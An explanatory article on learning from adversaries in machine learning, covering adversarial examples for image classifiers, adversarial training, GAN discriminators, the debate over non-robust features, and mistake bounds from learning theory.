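# Learning from adversaries: adversarial inputs, adversarial training and GAN discriminators as sources of training signal

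## What it means to learn from an adversary

Adversarial learning is a group of machine-learning methods that train a model on failures that an adversary finds. Most training uses collected examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them, and adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. An adversarial method adds an adversary, which may be a search procedure, a person or another model, to make the first model fail. Engineers have applied the idea to image classifiers, spam filters and robots. Since 2014 they have also used it to generate images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair a network that produces images with a second network that learns to tell them from real ones.

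### Training without an adversary

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, takes an image of 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, likens choosing the parameters to fitting a curve through data points: a loss function measures how bad the answers are, and training looks for the parameters that make the loss small. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If the image shows a 3, the loss is about 0.01 when the model assigns "3" a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

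The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry, and repeats this step with batch after batch of images. The learning signal is the information that determines how the parameters should change, which here is the gradient.

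Some tasks offer no such gradient. A unit test, for example, can show that a program works, but it provides no gradient when the program fails. The model then has to learn from a reward, which is a score for a finished output. The policy gradient converts rewards into parameter changes. The model samples an output, and the update makes that output more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains REINFORCE, one version of this procedure, in similar terms.

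The digit classifier could also learn from rewards. It would draw one digit at random according to its ten probabilities and receive a reward of 1 if the digit is right and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability of the right digit. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward-based update follows the gradient of *p* on average, while cross-entropy follows the gradient of log *p*, which is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*. If the classifier gives the right digit for an image a probability of 1 in 100, that image's gradient is therefore 100 times as large in cross-entropy training as in reward training.

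### What a score of 99% leaves out

Engineers judge the finished classifier on test images that were not used in training, since a model could score perfectly on the training images by memorising them. If it gets 99% of the test images right, the other 1% are a poor guide to what is wrong with it. They show only the mistakes it makes on that particular set of images, and training on them would make the test invalid. The training images may not help either, because a network can learn to classify all of them correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained two small digit-recognition networks that made no errors on the training images but misread about 1.5% and 1.6% of the test images.

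Collecting more examples at random is a slow way to find rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that confirming a failure rate is below some small number *r* takes at least 1/*r* trials. A carmaker that can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles has to drive at least 100 million miles to check. One of their simulated agents, a humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stay upright, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To find these falls faster, they built an adversary that used records of the agent's earlier, clumsier versions to predict which starting positions tend to end in a fall, then began tests from the riskiest ones. In the median case it needed 33 episodes to find a fall, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. On a simulated driving task, it needed 198 times fewer. The method depends on the old versions failing in ways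 that resemble the final one's failures, which was true in these two simulations but may not be true elsewhere.

With images, the adversary can change the input itself. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would flip the answer of their two networks. They found one for every training image, with a typical change per pixel of about 0.06. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either network. An adversarial example is an input that an adversary has altered or chosen so that the model errs, although the right answer is clear to a person. The error is called a forced failure, as opposed to one that a tester finds by chance. A blind spot is the region around the error where the model is wrong but ordinary test data don't show it.

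A classifier that scores 99% on a standard test can still fail on many adversarial inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described a digit network that misread 0.94% of test images. They then used the fast gradient sign method, a quick one-step search, to shift each pixel by up to 0.25. A network of the same kind misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The 0.25 limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and it is the largest change the adversary may make. People can still read the digits at that budget.

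Training on images found by the search reduced the error on such images to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from the search and almost none came from extra variety in the images. The effects of random pixel changes on the loss mostly cancel out, whereas the search changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

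Researchers still dispute why a model can be very accurate on average and yet close to error nearly everywhere. One explanation is geometric. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to determine which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search along the surface found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any model that errs on a small fixed share of the sphere has errors near most of the sphere's points. By their formula, a model with 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about 0.1.

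Real images are not spheres, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which covers the same theorem, judges that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. But the toy problem also produced a result about training. Gilmer and colleagues took a simpler network that already separated the two spheres perfectly and kept training it in the ordinary way. The average loss continued to fall while the worst-case loss rose sharply. After 1,000 steps a search could find errors, so at least in this setting, lowering the average loss introduced them.

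### A loop in four steps

Learning from an adversary is a cycle:

1. Find a failure of the current model.
2. Establish what the right answer would have been.
3. Update the model on that answer.
4. Search again, this time against the updated model.

For the digit classifier, all of this can happen within a single training run. The search turns an image of a 3 into one that the model classifies as an 8. Goodfellow and colleagues copied the label from the original image, so no new labeling was needed. They assumed that a change within the budget would not turn a 3 into a different digit. They gave altered and original images equal weight in the loss and kept making new altered images as the parameters changed.

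The second step, finding the correct answer, is harder in other tasks. Copying the original input's label works only while the perturbation budget is small, and a wrong label trains the model to make a mistake. If the adversary can write any sentence, a person or an automatic check has to supply the answer.

The fourth step distinguishes adversarial training from a one-off collection of hard examples. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it with new ones. With this method, a small network reached a test error below 1.2%. Networks of that size reached about 1.3% with dropout, a standard remedy against memorisation, and 1.6% with weight decay alone, a simpler remedy. However, the gain appeared only when the adversary also altered the signals passing between the network's layers.

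Security engineers know the same routine. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, advise designers to simulate attacks, devise countermeasures and repeat the process before a system goes into service, because a designer who waits for real attackers can only respond to the last attack.

### What the adversary controls

Biggio and Roli sort attackers by their goal, knowledge of the system and ability to manipulate data. For training, the ability to manipulate data matters most because it determines which failures an attacker can expose.

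The search in the digit example can change only the input, and only within its budget. It uses the model's gradients, so it suits developers better than outsiders. It can produce any number of failures, but all of them are small alterations of existing images.

A person who writes hard cases controls the whole input and can use knowledge of the task. Spammers write hard cases for filters, though not to help improve them. They misspelled the words that filters looked for and padded their messages with harmless ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images, and when filters began to extract text from images, they added noise to the images. Red-teaming is cooperative: people or models try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix it.

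The attacker can also be a trained model. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2017) had a robot learn to grasp objects while an adversary tried to make its grasps fail. The robot then grasped 82% of objects it hadn't seen before, compared with 68% for a robot trained without the adversary.

The discriminator of a GAN judges outputs rather than controlling inputs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a design in which a generator turns random numbers into images and the discriminator assigns each image a probability of being real. The generator trains to raise that probability for its own images, so an image that the discriminator identifies as generated counts as a failure. The generator also learns indirectly from real images. Every training step of the discriminator uses equal numbers of real and generated images,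 and the real ones give it a standard to judge by. The probabilities it assigns therefore carry information about what real images look like to the generator, which never receives a real image directly.

### The contest as a formula

A minimax problem is one in which one player minimises a quantity that the other maximises. Its general form is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in A}\ L(\theta, a)$$

The trainer chooses the parameters θ to make the loss *L* as small as possible when the adversary replies with the move *a* that makes it largest. The trainer can change only θ, and the adversary can change only *a*, within the allowed set *A*.

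For the digit classifier, *a* consists of pixel changes chosen separately for each image, within each image's budget ε, and *L* is the average loss on the altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts adversarial training in this form and traces the form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In a GAN, θ stands for the generator's parameters and *a* for the discriminator's, and *L* measures how well the discriminator separates real images from generated ones. The formula fits a person who writes hard cases more loosely, because nobody can write down the set *A*.

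Mądry and colleagues stress that if a solution keeps the loss small for every allowed *a*, no allowed attack can succeed. In practice, trainers alternate between a few steps of search and a step of training, and the search finds a bad case that may not be the worst one. A low loss against a weak adversary therefore doesn't rule out a high loss against a better one.

### From the perceptron to GANs

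Learning from mistakes is much older than deep networks. The perceptron, a linear classifier that Rosenblatt described in 1958, changes its parameters only when it gets an example wrong. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) recounts Novikoff's 1962 proof that if some boundary separates the two classes with a margin ρ, and no example is longer than *r*, the perceptron makes at most *r*²/ρ² updates. *Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons* (2015) adds that the guarantee is the same whether each update uses an arbitrary misclassified example or the worst one, so an adversary who picks the examples cannot force more updates than the bound allows. Research on deliberate attacks against learned classifiers began in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Biggio and Roli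 emphasize that date because many later papers begin the history with deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues brought adversarial examples to deep networks in December 2013, and compared training on them with hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of retraining a model on examples it gets badly wrong. GANs followed in June 2014, with an adversary that is itself a network and trains alongside the model it judges.

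## Finding adversarial inputs and reading what they reveal

### Following the gradient to an error

Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. A search for adversarial examples keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to an image's pixels. Moving the pixels along this gradient increases the model's loss on that image.

Szegedy and colleagues searched by solving a small optimisation problem for each image *x*. They chose a wrong label and looked for the change *r* that minimises

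$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\ \text{wrong label})$$

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term favors small changes, and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. They adjusted the weight *c* to find a small change that still flipped the answer. In one demonstration they altered photographs of various objects so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a photograph classifier, labeled all of them "ostrich". But the search was too expensive to run inside a training loop.

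The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient computation per image:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *y* is the correct label, and ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Every pixel changes by exactly ε, up if brightening it raises the loss and down if darkening it does. The size of each gradient entry doesn't matter because the budget limits each pixel separately, so a pixel with a small effect can change as much as one with a large effect.

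For a linear classifier with two classes, this step is the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to separate 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the step only approximates the most damaging change, because the gradient changes as the pixel values do. It still raised a network's error to 87% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Stronger attacks such as projected gradient descent take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

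### Why random testing misses the blind spot

A linear classifier shows where the adversary's advantage comes from. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

The adversary raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each input then adds 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.00031 to the score, and together they add

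$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical shift is then the standard deviation of the sum, which grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The adversary moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as a typical random change of the same size. If a score above zero means "cat", the adversary can flip the label of any cat photograph that scores below 0.96, while random changes rarely flip one that scores above a few hundredths. Fewer than one random pattern in ten million would move the score a tenth as far as the adversary does, so a tester who tries only random changes will conclude that the classifier is stable.

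The gap widens with image size. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, the ratio is about 388. These ratios are upper limits, reached when all the weights are equal. If a few weights dominate, the ratio is smaller. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar gap with handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The far smaller changes found by the search made every answer wrong.

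### Too linear, or too little data?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear classifiers, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and that near-linearity would also let thousands of small changes add up.

If the linear explanation is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, because any change in roughly the right direction will cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues had instead pictured them as rare "pockets" among correctly classified inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε for a single image, the wrong answers persisted over a long, unbroken range, as the linear explanation predicts. Different models also tended to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a shallow, nearly linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit,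 they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, the figure was 54.3%.

Later measurements count against the strong form of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' responses along straight lines away from an image. Many networks are linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. If linearity caused the errors, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region, but they did not. The networks were also less linear in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Small aligned changes can still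 add up in a network that is not fully linear, so the worked example is still a rough guide.

Another explanation is that the training set is too small. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described a simplified problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that also resists attack takes a number of examples proportional to √*d*, where *d* is the number of values in each input. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes adversarial examples to overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set. On this view, the boundary between two classes runs too close to the data in directions where the training images barely vary, and nothing in the training set corrects it.

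Networks have adversarial examples before any training, so too little data and overfitting can't fully explain them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends earlier proofs of this for networks with random weights. In a fully connected network with random weights and *d* inputs, changing the input by roughly 1/√*d* of its length is very likely to flip the sign of the output. For 3,072 inputs, that is about 2%. Training might remove this fragility, though, so the proofs don't explain why it persists in trained networks.

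### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs work because photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that people cannot see. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps. An adversary can reverse the faint ones with small changes to the pixels, which changes the model's answer while the picture looks the same to people.

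They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has picked the worst allowed change δ for every image:

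$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took a second image at random and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the first. They gave the altered image the first image's label. In principle, it carries only the features that the robust network uses, because anything else comes from the random starting image and has no connection to the label. They then trained a new network on these images without an adversary. For comparison, they built a control set the same way, using a network that had not been adversarially trained.

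The table gives each network's accuracy on the original test images. The budgets here limit the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images built from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
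| Images built from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore raised accuracy under the smaller attack from about 4% to 48%. Ordinary training does not make a network fragile on every dataset. However, the robust images came from an adversarially trained network, and the network trained on them kept less than a third of that network's accuracy under the larger attack.

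For the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. They numbered the ten classes, altered every image within a budget of 0.5 so that an ordinary network would assign it to the next class, and labelled it as that class. Every cat in the new training set still looks like a cat to a person but has a faint "deer" perturbation and the label "deer". A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong on normal test images. A network trained on the new set classified 43.7% of those images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the figure was 64.4%. With randomly chosen target classes, the two figures were 63.3% and 87.9%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help classify unaltered photographs.

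This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data would pick up the same faint features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabeled images. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. He trained a linear classifier on only ten features, all provably resistant to small changes. With random target classes, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images, so part of the accuracy in that variant came from ordinary, robust features. When the target was always the next class, it reached only 6.81%, which is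 below chance, so the 43.7% result for that variant is the stronger evidence.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered but completely mislabeled images. It still did well on the original test set, which showed that the perturbations are unnecessary. He treats the second experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply, accepts the finding and gives an example of how it could work. A moderately accurate model might label a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background. A second model trained on that label learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. In both experiments, the wrong labels pass on useful features of the first model.

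The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which constructed perturbations that exploited quirks of a single network and contained nothing another could learn from. He modified the standard attack so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks right. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack. But a newly trained network made the same error on only 0.8% of the images, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a new network trained on his images got 2.5% of normal test images right, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack.

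Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network was trained until it fit nearly all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

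Engstrom and colleagues replied that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs won't remove those. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples do. The evidence on both sides supports this narrower position. It is less clear whether the features are useful in general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions this because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them only from networks trained with labels.

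Nakkiran's reply also describes a risk of training on adversarial examples. Suppose every cat in the training set carries the faint "deer" perturbation but is still correctly labelled "cat", and the other classes follow the same pattern. The network can learn that deer features indicate a cat and may then label normal deer as cats. Using figures from Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran calculates that 43.7% of the network's answers on test images would be shifted in this way. Correct labels are therefore not enough if all the examples come from attacks on one fixed model. Searching for new adversarial examples against the updated network might catch the mistake.

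### Exponential misalignment

The preprint *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures the size of the blind spot instead of looking for its cause in particular features. It studies the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a concept with at least 90% confidence, which it calls the network's perceptual manifold. For "cat", this set includes photographs of cats and any other pattern of pixels that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

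To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%. They repeat this from many starting images and estimate how many independent directions the results vary in. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of the perpendicular directions in image space. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line, and equals the number of inputs if they vary equally in every direction. A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbors. It gives only a lower bound here, because an accurate value would require an enormous number of samples.

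For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs of each class. On ImageNet, the set for an ordinary network had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while the photographs had about 20. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts vastly more images as cats than people do. This is the "exponential misalignment" in the title. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had the same problem. Its set for "a photo of a bedroom" was no smaller than its set for a string of random letters.

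Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, and random starting images lay further from them. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images, the recognisable samples were of horses, dogs and deer, and those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

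The proposed link to adversarial examples is geometric. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any image, so a short step from a photograph of a dog is enough to reach the "cat" set. Salvatore and colleagues derive this for a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. For real networks, they report a correlation across 18 models, none of which was trained specifically to lower the dimension. The correlation therefore does not show whether lowering the dimension would make a network robust or whether robust training lowers it as a side effect.

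The correlation between fragility and high dimension is also less surprising than it seems, because of how dimension is measured. The samples start as noise, which varies in every direction. If a fragile network classifies them as cats after tiny changes, they remain close to the original noise and their participation ratio stays high, so fragility and high dimension are partly the same measurement. The comparison with people is also loose, because it uses photographs from a dataset to represent everything a person would recognise as a cat. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the human set must extend in more directions than the photographs do.

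### Diagnosing a single failure

None of these explanations covers every adversarial example, so an engineer who finds one, such as a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "dog", has to work out which explanation applies before training on it.

An engineer should check the label before examining the model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* describes using algorithms to flag suspicious labels in widely used test sets and people to check them. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. For an altered image of a cat, the engineer can ask several people what it shows without telling them the original label. If they no longer see a cat, the adversary has changed the right answer, so the original label no longer applies.

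Next, the engineer can give the same image to other models, preferably with different designs and training data. A shared error suggests a shared feature, while an error that occurs in only one model is more likely to be a quirk of that model. The baseline for comparison is how often random noise of the same size causes errors. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial digits made for one small network fooled another 6.6% or 20.3% of the time, depending on which network they were made for. Those rates are low, but larger random noise fooled neither network. An error that doesn't transfer still matters if the affected model is the one in use.

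To find which feature caused an error, the engineer can undo parts of the change one at a time. Nakkiran suggests that an attack which turns a dog into a plane may make the image bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. If restoring the original colors also restores the answer "dog", color caused the error. Many imperceptible changes can't be described so simply. With a large collection of failures, the engineer can instead follow the second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues and train a new model on the altered images, with the wrong answers as labels. If this model does better than chance on normal images, the altered images contain a feature that predicts the correct label on normal images.

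The error could still come from missing data or from a misleading feature. If the original model had seen few cats of this kind, adding normal photographs of them and retraining should remove the error. If the error persists and the suspect feature predicts the label in the new photographs too, more of the same data won't help, because using the feature still lowers the loss. The training set then needs correctly labeled images in which the feature points to the wrong class, and an adversary can produce them. If training images are mislabeled, the remedy is to correct the labels or shorten the training run, as in Nakkiran's black and white squares. A failure can also come from both missing data and a misleading feature. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a model which has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image, so it needs more images to reach the same accuracy.

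## When a failure carries more information than a success

After diagnosing a failure, engineers have to decide whether it is worth training on. The claim that models learn more from failures than from successes can mean that a failure produces a larger gradient, rules out more hypotheses about the right answer, or is rarer and so more surprising. Each of these holds under different conditions. A mislabeled photograph, for example, can be surprising and produce a large gradient while teaching the model something false.

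### Larger gradients

Consider a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a cat. It computes a score *s* and converts it into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The label *y* is 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is

$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

When *y* is 1, the loss is −log *p*, and its derivative with respect to *p* is −1/*p*. The derivative of *p* with respect to *s* is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two gives *p* − 1. The same steps give *p* when *y* is 0, so one formula covers both cases:

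$$\frac{dL}{ds} = p - y$$

If a photograph shows a cat and the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's score for "cat" has size 0.01. At a probability of 0.05, the size is 0.95, 95 times as large. The gradient on each parameter is this gradient multiplied by the parameter's effect on the score, so a confident mistake usually changes the parameters much more than a confident right answer.

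A few failures can therefore add about as much to the total size of the gradients on the scores as many successes do. Suppose the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on 990 photographs and 0.05 on the other 10. The 990 successes contribute 9.9 to that total and the 10 failures contribute 9.5, so about half of it comes from 1% of the photographs.

This depends on the loss. If the classifier is trained on right-or-wrong rewards instead, it learns less from a nearly hopeless case than from an uncertain one, because the average gradient on the score has size *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when the probability *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when *p* is 0.05 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99.

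A large gradient can also point the wrong way. If someone has labeled a photograph of a cat "not a cat" and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, the gradient is as large as for a real mistake, and the update makes the classifier worse. Such labels matter more as the classifier improves. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels and the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.99 for every photograph. The 995 good labels contribute 9.95 to the total size of the gradients, and the 5 bad ones contribute 4.95, about a third of the total. An adversary that searches the training set for high losses will pick out the bad labels first.

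Examples that are impossible to classify cause a different problem. If half the photographs in a set show cats, but all are too blurred for anyone to tell which, the classifier can do no better than assign each a probability of 0.5. Each photograph then produces a gradient of size 0.5. Updates from the cat photographs raise the score and updates from the others lower it, so they cancel on average. The gradients stay large however long training lasts, but the classifier can learn nothing more from them.

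### Ruling out hypotheses

A hypothesis is a possible rule for determining the right answers. Suppose an alarm goes off at or above some fixed temperature, a whole number from 1 to 1,000 degrees. That gives 1,000 hypotheses, one for each possible threshold. In each trial, the learner receives a temperature, predicts whether the alarm will go off, and finds out whether it was right.

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed a simple strategy for such problems, the halving algorithm. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that agrees with all the answers so far, and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. With *N* hypotheses, it makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes. The proof is short:

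1. At least half of the surviving hypotheses agree with the learner's prediction, because the learner follows the majority.
2. If the prediction is wrong, all of those hypotheses are wrong too. The learner removes them, and at most half of the list survives.
3. After *k* mistakes, at most *N*/2ᵏ hypotheses survive.
4. The true rule never leaves the list, so *N*/2ᵏ is at least 1, and *k* is at most log₂ *N*.

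For 1,000 thresholds, log₂ *N* is about 9.97, so the learner makes at most 9 mistakes. In the worst case, the list shrinks from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. An adversary can force all 9 mistakes by always asking about the middle of the surviving range.

A success removes the hypotheses in the minority, which is at most half of the list and may be none. The larger the majority, the more hypotheses a failure removes compared with a success. Once the learner knows that the alarm goes off at 500 degrees, every surviving hypothesis predicts that it will also go off at 700, so a success there removes nothing. If the first question is about 1 degree, 999 hypotheses predict silence. Silence would remove only one hypothesis, while an alarm would remove 999 and identify the threshold. If the first question is about 500 degrees, the hypotheses split evenly, and a success removes as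 many as a failure.

The bound holds for any sequence of questions, including one chosen by an adversary, and Littlestone notes that it still holds if the learner ignores its successes. It assumes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, two possible answers, and corrections that are always accurate. One false correction can permanently remove the true hypothesis. The bound also doesn't limit how long the 9 mistakes take to appear, since an adversary can keep repeating an easy question.

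The bound is of very little use for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the bound would be 32 million mistakes, and no computer could store the list of settings. Gradient training also doesn't rule out hypotheses, because each update shifts the parameters only slightly and a later one can undo it. The halving argument shows how much an ideal learner can learn from a failure, but a network may learn much less from the same failure.

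### Learning from counterexamples

In the alarm problem, the questions come from outside. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that proposes a complete rule to a teacher. The teacher either confirms the rule or returns a counterexample, an input that the rule gets wrong. This is the cycle of adversarial training with an adversary that finds an error whenever one exists. If the learner may propose any rule, including the majority vote of the surviving hypotheses, it needs only about log₂ *N* proposals, whichever counterexamples the teacher picks.

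Littlestone showed that the two settings are nearly interchangeable. Any learner that makes at most *M* mistakes on a sequence of questions can find the rule with at most *M* + 1 proposals. For the alarm, that would be at most 10 proposals.

The value of a counterexample also depends on the proposal it refutes. Suppose the unknown rule accepts exactly one password, a string of 10 binary digits, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. If the learner has to propose one particular string each time, the teacher can answer "that string is wrong", which removes only one hypothesis. Angluin proved that such a learner may need 1,023 proposals. If the learner can instead propose that no string is the password, the only possible counterexample is the password itself, so one failure identifies the rule.

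In practice, few teachers can confirm a whole rule, so Angluin suggests testing the proposed rule on random inputs instead and accepting it if it passes every test. A rule that errs on at least 1% of random inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 such tests. The learner therefore probably ends up with a rule close to the true one, though it may still be wrong on a small share of inputs.

For some problems, learning from counterexamples alone is too slow. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, such as all binary strings with an even number of 1s. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* recounts a proof that no learner can identify every regular language in polynomial time using only counterexamples. Angluin's L* algorithm, described in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence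 Queries*, avoids this limit by also querying whether strings of its choice belong to the language, and a "yes" can be as useful as a "no".

### Learning from positive examples alone

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied the opposite situation, in which the learner gets no counterexamples. It sees strings from an unknown language one after another, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string it guesses the language, but nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the correct language and then never changes its guess.

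Suppose the candidate languages are {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, plus the infinite language that contains every string of a's. If the true language stops at five a's and the learner guesses the infinite one, every string it sees will fit the guess, so nothing corrects the mistake. If the learner instead always guesses the smallest language that fits, and the true language is the infinite one, it will have to change its guess forever because longer strings keep arriving.

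*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts Gold's general result that no learner can succeed on a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Negative examples solve the problem. The learner can guess the infinite language until it sees a string marked as not belonging to the true language. The true language must then be finite, and a learner can identify a finite language from its strings.

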